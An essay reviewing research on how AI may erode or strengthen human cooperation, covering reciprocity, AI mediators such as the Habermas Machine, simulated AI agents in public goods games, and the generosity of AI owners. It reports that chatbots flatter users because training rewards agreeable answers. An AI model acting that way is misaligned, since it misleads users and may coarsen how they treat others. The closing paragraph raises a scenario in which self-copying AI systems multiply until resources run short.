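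Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, developed a version of this argument about markets. In her model, people either swap goods with one partner they know well or buy from strangers for money. Anyone who fails to return a favour loses the partner, and the easier it is to buy things elsewhere, the less that loss matters. A large market can therefore destroy reciprocal exchange even where everyone would be better off keeping it. Conversely, if most people rely on personal connections, there are few strangers to trade with, and the connections can persist even when a market would work better. Kranton applies the model to the !Kung of southern Africa, who gave up reciprocal exchange after they encountered Botswana's market economy. She argues that the market reduced the punishment for cheating and offered goods that exchange partners could not supply.

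AI may weaken reciprocity more than markets do. People tend to keep exchanging favors when a market has too few buyers and sellers to be useful, but someone can use an AI assistant whether or not anybody else does. AI can also help with many kinds of tasks, whereas a neighbor who is an accountant can check a tax return but probably can't translate a lease.

Some people dispute that markets erode goodwill. *Mean Markets or Kind Commerce?* presents a theory in which trading makes people more considerate, along with experiments that broadly fit it. But the theory may not apply to AI assistants, which remove the contact with other people that markets involve.

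The example also keeps the giver's cost at 2, but AI could reduce it. If AI cut the cost to 0.5, the chance of meeting again would only need to exceed 0.17, a lower threshold than before AI arrived. This would matter for favours that still need a person, such as a repair by a handy neighbour who uses AI to look up the instructions. Where AI does the whole job, the person with the problem can use it directly.

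### What people lose when they stop asking

When people ask each other for help, they also build relationships. The Rithm Project's *Missed Connections* describes a group chat in which advice came with jokes and stories of other people's struggles, and a question about bottle nipples could end in an invitation for pizza. At work, help builds the networks that people later draw on. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, begun in 1986 at the American research laboratory Bell Labs, of why some staff did so much better than others. It found that the top performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they swapped ideas and expertise, and were no cleverer than the rest.

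Asking a colleague for help also means admitting to not knowing something and perhaps owing a favour, as Chow and colleagues explain. A private question to a chatbot avoids both. That is convenient, but owing favours helps keep people in touch, because someone who owes a neighbour a favour has a reason to see her again. Kranton quotes the anthropologist Carol Stack, who studied a poor African-American community where people gave things so that the receiver would be obliged to them later.

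AI would also weaken cooperation based on reputation. For indirect reciprocity to work, the chance of knowing someone's reputation has to pass the same threshold, which AI raises from 0.2 to 0.67 in the example. People would have fewer favours to observe and talk about, so they would know less about who is reliable, and that chance would fall as the threshold rose.

The effect would probably reach acquaintances before close friends. Siblings and old friends can be almost certain of meeting again, so they stay above even a high threshold, but a former classmate or a colleague on another floor may not. In *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age*, Fisher (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that AI competes best with people who are not very invested in us, so networks could shrink "from the outside in". Acquaintances are also the most likely to know of jobs that our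 friends haven't heard about, and Fisher cites an estimate that half of jobs and internships come through personal connections. She thinks people can avoid this loss if they also use AI to seek out new contacts.

Some engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, say the questions they used to ask colleagues now go to Claude first. One engineer was sad to "need" colleagues less and noticed that junior staff asked fewer questions.

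Asking for help could also become harder as it becomes rarer. Irritated office workers used to answer simple questions with a link to a website called Let Me Google That For You. Chow and colleagues suggest that AI widens the range of problems people think they should be able to solve alone, so workers may not ask for help for fear of looking incompetent. This is speculation, but many people already find asking hard. The Markup's *AI is helping students be more independent* (2025) describes a course at the University of Massachusetts Boston that teaches students to approach professors and mentors. The course's founders concluded that the key to its success was helping students overcome their aversion to asking for help.

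### From a curt message to a social norm

The argument from habit is that AI may change how people treat each other even in the conversations it does not replace. Researchers have long held that people treat computers much as they treat other people, for instance by being polite to them. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people can also carry habits formed in talking to AI into their dealings with each other, which is called norm leakage. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are sycophantic when they flatter users or agree with them without good reason. Gu and colleagues cite evidence for the beginning of the process and for short-lived carry-over, but they present lasting change as a hypothesis.

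A team leader who dislikes a chatbot's summary can type "Wrong. Shorter." and get a new version within seconds. A colleague who received that message might sulk, answer back or complain to others. Browning and LeCun argue in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* that such reactions make even selfish people follow social norms, because breaking them risks gossip, shame and exclusion. A chatbot has no feelings to hurt and no social standing to defend, so the team leader risks none of these penalties by being rude to it.

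The team leader then learns that being curt works. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people gave chatbots more direct commands and used fewer polite phrases than they would with a person. Training may reinforce this lesson, because developers often adjust a model according to how people rate its answers, and people tend to favour agreeable ones. So when she is blunt, she gets a pleasant reply as well as a quick one. Researchers have measured this flattery, but Gu and colleagues say only that it may make norm leakage worse.

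Over several months, the team leader could come to expect any capable assistant to answer instantly and without argument. Gu and colleagues only propose that repeated use may gradually alter some users' expectations, and they call it an open question whether, when and for whom those expectations extend to human relationships. If they did, she might send "Wrong. Shorter." to her deputy and resent it when he explained why the details mattered. Most of the evidence on such carry-over comes from brief experiments, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions after three weeks with a sycophantic AI.

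In the last step, curtness among many individuals becomes a norm, so that people in general accept it and stop punishing it. Gu and colleagues say it is unknown whether individual changes add up to a change in norms. Cahn and Schneier (2024) had already warned in *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* that AI could make people's interactions with each other blander, more biased or ruder.

### Effects on people who never used the machine

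A norm can change only if the habits of AI users spread to other people. In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, Christakis (2023) argues that AI's effects on how people treat each other, which he calls "social spillovers", can reach people who took no part in the original exchange. For example, a child who hears a parent bark "Alexa: weather!" at a voice assistant may conclude that this is how one talks to people, and then talk to classmates the same way.

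An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Christakis (2019), in *How AI Will Rewire Us*, compares AI's externalities with those of cars, which must have brake lights mainly to protect the drivers behind. Neither the buyer of a voice assistant nor the company that sells it has much reason to think about its effects on other people's children. Christakis therefore wants governments to look for such effects before the products spread.

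Machines could also affect a group by taking part in it. If a machine contributes nothing, people who cooperate only when others do may contribute less, and their neighbours may then do the same. In experiments by Christakis and his colleagues, a few selfish programs were enough to end cooperation among human players, but programs that made mistakes, or admitted them, helped groups work together. However, the players in the selfish-program experiment believed they were dealing with people, and might have ignored a free-rider they knew to be a machine.

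Drivers constantly cooperate with strangers, for example by letting each other in at junctions. In 2019 Christakis also feared that people who rode in driverless cars would get worse at this for lack of practice. By 2023 he could point to experiments in which people repeatedly played chicken, with two cars heading towards each other. People who had been able to let a machine decide whether to swerve were afterwards less likely to take turns giving way, and they crashed more often when they drove without its help. But the experiments were about giving way on the road, and people who drive less can still practise cooperating with strangers in queues, shops and crowded trains.

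### Objections and replies

AI could give people more time for each other, for example by saving them an hour of paperwork that they can spend with friends. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. At work, people who are interrupted by fewer routine questions could be more willing to help with difficult ones. Chow and colleagues cite research in which AI use increased employees' need for company and led them to help coworkers more.

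The reply to the argument that AI frees up time for company is that people also need an occasion to meet. Zhao and colleagues point out that AI can replace the person somebody would have asked, and can also take over tasks that would have brought people together incidentally. A man who rings his cousin for a recipe may hear twenty minutes of family news. If he gets the recipe from a chatbot, he saves the twenty minutes but has no particular reason to ring. In their trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more of other people, which is hard to explain if AI had been freeing up their time for company.

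Sceptics of norm leakage can argue that people know the difference between a machine and a person. Dog owners, for example, give their dogs commands without speaking to their friends that way. Gu and colleagues accept that curt habits may stay confined to AI, especially where close relationships or high stakes are involved, and that text messaging had already made people terse. But they cite an experiment by Tey and colleagues in which all participants talked to the same AI model, but only some knew it was an AI. Those who knew made more demands, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. Knowing that they were talking to a machine seems to have caused the effect.

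This result raises a problem for one remedy that Gu and colleagues suggest, which is to make the boundary between human and machine more obvious, for example with voices that don't sound human. If people become more demanding because they know they are talking to a machine, a clearer label might make them more demanding of machines, even if it helped them avoid treating people the same way. Only an experiment comparing different designs could settle this.

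People have had similar fears about other technologies. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether the internet keeps people from their families and friends. National Geographic reports a more recent worry that people who hire help through an app miss chances for kindness and reciprocity. Christakis argues that cities, printing, the telephone and the internet left love, friendship, cooperation and teaching much as they were, but that machines designed to look and act like people could affect these directly. A telephone call still needs a person at the other end. Zhao and colleagues argue more modestly that earlier technologies also let people manage without each other, but that AI does so across many more activities.

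Christakis's history can also support the opposite conclusion. If cooperation survived the move into cities and every later invention, it must be robust, and he describes the capacity for it as genetically inherited. AI is therefore unlikely to remove that capacity within a few generations. But people can keep the capacity and use it less, as the !Kung did when they gave up reciprocal exchange.

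## The case that AI will help people cooperate, perhaps too much

AI could also give people more reason to cooperate. To be useful to a group, people have to know what its other members need and are likely to do. AI makes both easier to find out, so Bryson expects people to put more of their effort into groups. She has mixed feelings about this, because a group that can predict what its members will do can also control them.

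### Dividing effort between oneself and the group

Bryson's main example is a worker on a collective farm. The state makes the farms compete by giving more water, seed and fertiliser to whichever does best. Not everyone on the farm earns enough to have a family. The worker can seek promotion to get a larger share of what the farm produces, or he can help it produce more. Which is better depends on the worker and the farm's circumstances. A charismatic worker may gain more by seeking promotion, and a clever one by improving the harvest. In a drought, a place in management may be essential. If a new fertiliser gave every farm plenty, it would be more useful to press for fair shares.

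AI could favour the group by helping people recognise when a familiar kind of cooperation is worthwhile and who would make a good partner, and by helping them discover kinds that nobody has tried. Suppose the farm has 50 workers and an hour of self-promotion is worth 4 units to our worker. An hour on a joint project produces 300 units for the farm if the others need the project and join in, and nothing if they don't. His share of the 300 is 6. If half the projects he chooses succeed, an hour on them is worth 3 units to him on average, so he promotes himself. If AI helps him choose better and 80 per cent succeed, the average rises to 4.8 units, so he works on joint projects instead.

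But the same AI might tell him which manager is about to retire and what the selection panel likes to hear. If that raised the value of self-promotion from 4 units to 5, he would go back to promoting himself. Bryson's prediction therefore requires AI to raise the value of joint projects more than that of individual ambition. This is plausible because a joint project depends on the wishes and behaviour of many people, so there is more for AI to find out. However, she bases the prediction mainly on simulations and on research into people, animals and microbes, and she assumes that commercial AI will stay affordable.

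### The costs of stronger groups

A group can cooperate more than is good for it. Bryson describes research on two strains of yeast, one of which releases enzymes that digest food outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb it. The other strain lives largely on food its neighbours have digested. The first strain produces more enzyme than is efficient, and a mixture of the two uses the food best. People can also overinvest in public goods. For example, a village would do so if every resident sat on every committee.

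Stronger groups may also police their members more. Bryson argues that if people want to police each other as much as before, and AI makes it easier, they will do more of it. She suggests this may already have happened to parents in Britain and America, where the authorities have arrested some for leaving a child unattended for a few minutes. She admits that another possible explanation is that people value each life more as they grow richer.

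Policing does not always raise contributions, either. Bryson discusses public goods experiments in which some players in nearly every population paid to punish people who had given generously. Punishing free-riders increased giving, but punishing generous players only made contributions more varied. Better surveillance would help people punish generous contributors as well as free-riders.

Knowing everything about other people could also make trust unnecessary. *Evolutionary Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, by Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson, discusses simulations of a game in which an investor gives money to a partner, the money triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Simulated investors learn to trust strangers when they know only some partners' records. If they know everyone's record, they stay with the best partner and never risk money on a stranger. The earlier formula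 for indirect reciprocity implied that knowing more reputations always favours helpful people. That may still be true when everyone's record is public, but someone with no record would find it harder to get help. Wilson and colleagues add that trust lets people in desperate trouble act without first seeking society's approval.

Bryson's worry about rulers draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fair laws from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what place in society they will have. Rulers with good predictions might know what positions they and their children are likely to occupy, and perhaps who will win the next election. A minister certain that her family will never need unemployment benefit has less reason to keep it generous. This could happen even while rulers still depended on people's work. But powerful families have always had a fair idea of their children's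 prospects, so AI would add to knowledge they already have.

People in a stronger group might not share power equally. Bryson notes that monkeys tend to have stricter hierarchies when they prefer food that an animal can guard, such as fruit, than when they prefer insects. By analogy, human hierarchies may become stricter if a few organisations can guard the data and computing power behind AI. She thinks the outcome depends on the institutions people build now, and recommends protecting privacy by law and defending "both group and individual eccentricity".

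### Machines that copy their partners

Bryson treats AI mainly as a source of knowledge. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, asked what might happen if AI systems played the public goods game themselves. Their study, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026, is a computer simulation with no human players.

Each simulated player has a fixed probability of paying one unit into the pot. Players meet in groups of five, and the game multiplies the pot by *r*. Each unit therefore returns *r*/5 to the player who paid it, so contributing is worthwhile only if *r* is at least 5. All 1,024 players start with a 50 per cent chance of contributing. In each generation, every player has five games as the "central" player, and only these games count towards that player's score. Players with higher scores leave more descendants, who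 inherit their probability of contributing, except that 1 per cent of the time a mutation replaces it with a random one. Hintze and Adami ran the simulation for 10,000 generations and averaged the results of 100 runs. They replaced between none and all of the central player's neighbours with AI agents. In the control runs, which had no AI, players began to cooperate only when *r* was about 5.

Hintze and Adami first made the AI agents contribute every time. Total contributions rose, but only because the agents themselves contributed, and the players' threshold for cooperating did not change. As in the four-player game described earlier, having generous partners does not reduce the reward for free-riding.

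When players could decide how often the AI agents contributed, the players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money. The threshold again did not change. Michigan State University's *Study asks*, a summary of the published version, describes this arrangement as making matters worse.

Only agents that copied the central player changed the players' behaviour. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of the four neighbours are such agents. When the central player contributes one unit, these agents add 4*ρ* units on average, so the pot grows by 1 + 4*ρ* instead of 1. The player gets back *r*(1 + 4*ρ*)/5, and so recovers the contribution when *r* is at least 5/(1 + 4*ρ*).

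| Share of neighbours that copy | Lowest multiplier at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 5.00 |
| A quarter | 2.50 |
| Half | 1.67 |
| Three quarters | 1.25 |
| All | 1.00 |

The simulated players followed this formula closely. The formula also applies to the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6. If two of the other three players are copying machines, a player who pays in 20 units causes them to pay in 40 more between them. The extra 60 units become 96, and the player's share is 24, which is more than the 20 paid in.

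Somebody has to supply those 40 units, however. The simulation never counts the AI agents' earnings, so their contributions are in effect a gift to the players. Hintze and Adami suggest that self-driving cars could make room for other drivers to merge, but this would delay the cars' own passengers, and owners might not want a car that does that.

The simulated players also lack the most common human disposition, which is to give more when others give. Roughly half the participants in the experiments by Weber and colleagues did this. Machines that always contribute might encourage such people. Han and colleagues cite other models in which a small number of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation, though this depends on how strongly success determines which behaviour spreads. They also cite an experiment in which people who always cooperated helped to sustain cooperation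 among more selfish ones. Hintze and Adami's simulation therefore doesn't show that generous machines are useless. It better supports the claim that a machine that responds to what people do can change their incentives, provided it observes them accurately. Hintze and Adami assumed that the machine makes no mistakes.

### AI as a go-between

AI can also help people reach agreements. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed making cooperation its own research field within AI. They wanted researchers to study how AI could help people and machines understand one another, communicate, make credible commitments and build institutions. Some of this work is about how AI agents behave in dilemmas of their own, and some is about AI as a mediator between people.

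In the best-known experiment on mediation, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts. Participants ranked the leading statements and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

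The researchers compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 439 people in 75 groups and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for popular statements. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. The system was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

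In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the proportions of a group on each side of an issue. After mediation the gap had widened by about eight percentage points on average, so groups had moved towards a common position. Taipei Times (2024) compares this to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly split question. In one set, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. No such change occurred among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator had written the better statement, so mediation itself may have been responsible, rather than the AI.

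The system gave weight to minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

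These are respectable results, but the experiment measured agreement rather than cooperation. Participants only had to endorse a paragraph, not pay for the policies they agreed on or keep any promise to one another. Agreement matters because people often cannot act together without it, but flatmates can all approve a cleaning rota and then not follow it.

Later work has focused on whether AI mediation could include many more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of combining mass participation, equality and careful discussion. Everybody can vote in a referendum without discussing the question, and the citizens' assemblies where people do discuss it have few seats. A language model could in principle read thousands of opinions, but people would still have to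 write them, read the replies and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies limited human attention as the main obstacle and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

People may not want to take part in deliberation run by AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They might have changed their minds if they had seen what an AI mediator could produce. But the British participants had volunteered for an online study, so we can learn little from them about people who would refuse.

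AI might also make private bargains cheaper. Suppose two neighbours share a drive, and resurfacing it would cost £900 and be worth £600 to each of them. They could gain £300 between them. If working out who pays what costs each neighbour £200 in lost evenings and legal advice, they won't resurface it. If an AI assistant reduces that cost to £50 each, they can resurface the drive and still be £200 better off between them. The saving could be much larger for a street of 50 households, which contains 1,225 pairs of neighbours who might disagree. But each neighbour has a reason to understate how much the work is worth to him so that he pays less of the bill, and an AI assistant may make that bluff easier. Tessler and colleagues suggest contract negotiation as a use for their system, but did not test it on people with money to divide.

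In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues tested whether AI could design rules for sharing money. People with unequal starting sums played an investment game much like the public goods game, and the researchers trained an AI system to find a rule for dividing the proceeds that players would vote for. The resulting rule reduced the initial inequality and penalised free-riders, and a majority preferred it to rules designed by people. This is closer to cooperation than agreeing on a statement is, because the rule affected what players earned by contributing. But a majority can also vote for a rule that exploits everybody else, so the vote doesn't prove that the rule was fair.

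### Who controls the go-between

Whoever builds an AI mediator has to choose how to weigh different people's wishes against each other. Suppose five people would score one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another draft 6 from everyone. The first has the higher total, 37 against 30, and would win a vote by four to one. A mediator built to protect the least satisfied person would choose the second. Tessler, Evans and colleagues present being able to adjust this rule as an advantage, because the rule is explicit and a community could decide to give minorities more influence, but it is an advantage only if the community makes that decision rather than the system's owner.

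The participants in the 2024 experiment knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but saw only a few of the drafts it considered. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that any slant in the statements was moving people's opinions. That is reassuring about a system whose makers were trying to be fair, but it is much weaker evidence about one whose owner wanted a particular result. Small choices of wording can matter. In *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas* (2025), an online experiment with 265 participants, people cooperated more when a virtual agent drew attention to important features of the game, but became slightly more selfish when it commented on the consequences of their actions.

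Small minorities could lose out even with an honest owner. The Taipei Times reports that Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, worries that some groups may be too small to influence a statement that affects them badly. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the population, about nine in ten randomly chosen groups of five will include none of its members, and weighting opinions differently within those groups cannot help it.

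### After the AI is gone

If people cooperate only while a machine makes it worthwhile, the gains will disappear when the machine is removed. Hintze and Adami's formula implies this, since the threshold returns to 5 when there are no copying agents left. The British deliberation experiments don't show whether the gains would last, because participants gave their final opinions immediately after the last round. There is some reason to expect the effect to fade, since contributions among the borrowers in Sierra Leone jumped when staff reminded them of their duties and then fell again.

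Garson argues that when people have to go on dealing with each other, a mediator may be trying to teach them how to behave as well as to find an agreement, and that the Habermas Machine gives them no chance to explain their feelings or develop empathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A divorced couple who use an AI mediator to arrange every school holiday may argue less but get no better at arranging one by themselves.

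An agreement can outlast the mediator if people turn it into a rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the system for allocating donated kidneys. The process took 20 years and produced a ten-variable formula that hospitals could apply without repeating the discussion. If AI shortened such a process to two years, people could keep using the resulting rule after the AI was switched off.

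### Cooperation against outsiders

Another difficulty with Bryson's collective farm is that anything that unites its workers also makes it a stronger rival to other farms. Competition with those farms is part of the workers' reason to help each other. Bryson says her argument is not a recipe for world peace, but she hopes AI will help people cooperate as a species against threats such as climate change and pandemics.

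Companies might even design AI to favour insiders. Hintze and Adami imagine a car maker advertising its brand by making its vehicles especially courteous to each other. Drivers of that brand would merge smoothly while others waited. Han and colleagues point out that most models treat artificial agents as independent, but agents belonging to the same firm or interest group could act together against its competitors.

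A more serious case is a political technique described by Wilson and colleagues, in which campaigners use AI to find people who share a minority opinion, introduce them to one another and encourage them to become politically active. Meeting so many like-minded people can convince them that they are the majority and that the authorities are hiding it. Such a movement may need its members to cooperate a great deal, giving time and money to a cause whose benefits they share, while their relations with everyone else get worse.

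Mediation could reduce this kind of conflict or increase it, depending on who is in the group. In about 77 per cent of the main discussions run by Tessler and colleagues, members started out on different sides, so any agreement they reached brought opponents closer together. A party that used the same system only among its own members might settle its internal quarrels sooner and then take a firmer position against its opponents.

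## The case that cooperation will outlast the need for it

Members of a political party who settle their quarrels to win an election may stop cooperating once it is over. But people also help others when they have nothing to gain. Tourists tip waiters they will never see again, and people who find a wallet post it back to a stranger. If enough cooperation is like this, people could keep helping one another even after machines took over most useful work.

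Three further arguments support this hope. Elites may become so rich that keeping everyone in comfort would cost them relatively little, so even slight generosity would be enough. People may always want care, esteem and company from other people. Rights and institutions often last longer than the circumstances that produced them.

### Helping people who cannot return the favour

In dictator games, where the recipient can neither reward nor punish the giver, the average gift is 28 per cent. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, summarised more than a hundred of the experiments behind this figure, which included 616 versions of the game according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a register of replications, records a later check by Zhang and Ortmann. They confirmed most of Engel's findings,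 but found that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient. Giving nothing is then no longer the meanest choice, so some of the usual giving probably comes from a wish not to seem mean.

Many people around the world, not only students in rich countries, are willing to help strangers. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) gave the same choice to more than 50,000 people in 125 countries, pairing each with a stranger from their own country. Cooperating was costly, and if both players cooperated, a climate charity received a donation, so most of the benefit went to people neither player would ever meet. Worldwide, 69 per cent cooperated, with national rates ranging from 28 to 92 per cent.

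These experiments show that many people will help without expecting a return, but every participant had grown up among people who needed each other. How long this willingness would last without that need depends on where it comes from. It could last for thousands of years if it is mainly inherited, but could fade within a few generations if parents have to teach it.

*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) is the longest record of how cooperation between strangers has changed. It pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. In each study, strangers played either a public goods game or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper measured cooperation as the share of money that people contributed or the share of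 people who chose to cooperate. This rate rose from 0.38 to 0.46 after adjustment for differences between the experiments (Walters, 2022, *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*).

The rise in cooperation is small. In *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, the year of the experiment accounts for only 2 per cent of the differences in cooperation between samples. Letting players talk to each other made about as much difference as a century of the trend would. In one statistical model, cooperation rises until 1999 and then levels off, but Yuan and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the trend departed from a straight line. Nearly all the samples consisted of college students, so the results may not hold for Americans in general.

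Still, the study is evidence against the common belief that Americans have become less cooperative. According to *Cooperation among strangers has increased since the 1950s* (2022), a summary by the American Psychological Association, people came to expect less cooperation from each other over the same period. This is puzzling because conditional cooperators should give less when they expect less from others.

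The rise in cooperation among Americans does not show that cooperation survived a loss of need, even though Americans also became richer and more of them lived alone. When Yuan and colleagues removed the general trend over time from all their measures, cooperation no longer rose and fell with wealth, city living or living alone, though they warn that this check was crude. A more basic problem is that someone who lives alone in a city may need relatives less but depends on strangers for almost everything. In *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2023) used 254 studies to find a steeper rise in cooperation in China between 1999 and 2019, and they suggest that people there had come to depend more on strangers as work became more specialised. Advanced AI would reduce people's need for strangers as well, and neither study can show what would happen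 then.

### When generosity costs almost nothing

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) expects cooperation to increase with wealth, both in human societies and among AI systems, because sharing is easier for those who have plenty. In his example, a forager who has found more food than she can use gives some to another who has found none. She loses little by giving it away, but the food may save his life, and he may later save hers.

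Advanced AI could make sharing very cheap. Suppose the world produces 100 units of goods today and AI raises this to 10,000. One per cent of the new total would equal everything the world produces now. The owners of the machines could keep the other 99 per cent and still give everyone else, on average, today's standard of living, provided the population had not grown. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as Vallstrom argues, an owner whose income had grown a hundredfold would lose only about 0.2 per cent of the resulting gain in well-being by giving up one per cent of that income. In the earlier model of a ruler's spending, this means that the term for care grows as the ruler gets richer.

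The calculation assumes that output grows a hundredfold, which would take about 156 years at 3 per cent a year and about 18 at 30 per cent. If output had grown only tenfold, providing the same 100 units would take 10 per cent of it. AI also cannot multiply land by a hundred, so people with one per cent of the world's income might afford plenty of food and medicine but be outbid by the owners of data centres for somewhere to live.

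Experiments on whether the rich share more give mixed results. In *Donors Likely to Give Less if They Stand to Benefit*, Daniels describes a study in which millionaires gave away 71 per cent of the money when the recipient was poor, compared with 28 per cent in similar studies of other people. But the stakes in a laboratory game are trivial to millionaires, so the result is weak evidence that they would share a fortune. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, people whose money had doubled by luck gave away about 37 per cent, while people whose money had not changed gave about 27 per cent. In other experiments, however, people gave less when they felt entitled to the money, and the owners of AI companies will probably feel that they earned theirs.

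Vallstrom also notes that people in dictator games give away a smaller share as the sum grows, which counts against his prediction. But the argument does not depend on the share staying high. If a person had a hundred times as much money and gave away 1 per cent of it instead of 28 per cent, the gift would still be more than three times as large as before.

### What only other people can provide

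Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, yet people still play each other and pay to watch the best human players. They care who wins partly because the players are people. People may value many other things partly because they come from a person. A compliment can mean more from a friend, who could have withheld it, than from a machine designed to please. A patient may want to be with someone who knows what it is like to be afraid of dying.

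If these wants last, people will still need each other even when machines provide all their food and medicine. They will have a reason to be good company and to keep promises, because others can choose to spend their time with someone else. This could support a good deal of everyday cooperation. People without jobs would also have something to offer that no machine could replace.

However, it would do less for their standing. A rich family needs a limited number of friends and admirers, and can find most of them among other rich families. Some people would be in demand as companions or performers, but an owner of robots would not need the company of billions of strangers. The argument also depends on human wants staying fixed. A generation that grew up with AI companions might be content with them, and nobody has yet been able to study this over a whole lifetime.

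### Norms and rights that outlast their causes

Customs can survive long after people forget why they began. Andre and colleagues found more cooperation with strangers in countries where the medieval Church had more influence. One explanation is that the Church banned marriage between cousins, which loosened ties within extended families and pushed people to deal with outsiders. The researchers also found that among migrants living in the same country, groups with more distant ancestries differed more in how often they cooperated.

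These are correlations, and Andre and colleagues do not claim to have found causes. But they suggest that norms can persist for centuries. Low cooperation in some countries may persist in the same way, so a society that lost the habit of cooperating might not easily recover it. The people who kept these norms through the centuries also continued to need other people, although which people they needed changed.

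Rights are also protected by people's expectations of one another. A government that wanted to abolish state pensions would need legislators to change the law, officials to stop the payments and judges to allow it. Each of these people expects the others to follow the existing rules, and anyone who breaks them alone risks dismissal, so the right can survive even if most of them no longer see much point in it. This protection weakens if AI systems that answer to one person replace the officials, because that person no longer has to persuade anybody.

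Even a fairly secure right may not last indefinitely. If the chance of losing it is one in a thousand each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the yearly chance is one in a hundred, that falls to about 37 per cent. In the past, people who lost a right could win it back by refusing to work or fight. If nobody needed their work or military service, a right lost during one bad decade could be lost permanently.

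### Gifts that can be withdrawn

The landlord who bought harvesting machines might be kind and let his former workers stay on rent-free. They could eat better than when he needed them. But they would hesitate to complain about a leaking roof, and if his daughter inherited the estate and wanted a golf course, they would have to leave. They would have no standing to demand support, because it would depend on his goodwill.

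He could instead give them the deeds to their cottages, which courts could enforce against his daughter as well as him. A generous generation of AI owners could likewise give the public shares or land instead of an allowance, and if their wealth had grown enough, they would hardly notice the cost. On this view, the owners' kindness would only have to last until people had secured legal rights to what they were given.

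But sharing power does not become easier as people grow richer. An owner with a hundred times as much money can give away the equivalent of today's fortune and keep 99 per cent of what he has, but a ruler who lets voters dismiss him gives up just as much control in a rich country as in a poor one. He may therefore be generous with money and still refuse to let anyone force him to keep giving. A court can enforce the tenants' deeds only if the landlord has to obey it.

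### Whether competition would punish kindness

The main reply to this optimism is that kindness puts people at a disadvantage against rivals who spend nothing on it. Suppose two owners of AI companies start with equal wealth and earn the same rate of return. One reinvests all output, while the other gives away a fixed share *s* and reinvests the rest. If the selfish owner's wealth grows by a factor *G*, the generous owner's grows by roughly *G*^(1 − *s*). The table shows the generous owner's wealth as a percentage of the selfish owner's.

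| Growth of the selfish owner's wealth | Generous owner gives away 1% of output | Generous owner gives away 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 95% | 63% |
| 10,000-fold | 91% | 40% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 87% | 25% |

Giving away 1 per cent is hardly a handicap, even after enormous growth, but giving away 10 per cent is a serious one. Owners would have to give away that much to provide today's output for everyone when the economy had grown only tenfold. Generosity would therefore be most expensive early on, while they were still competing with each other. The table leaves out anything generosity brings in return, such as allies.

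In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge addressed a more drastic version of the objection, which he took from the writer Scott Alexander. AI systems can copy themselves quickly, so they might multiply until resources ran short. Any value that did not help a system acquire resources would then die out, whatever the system's makers had intended.

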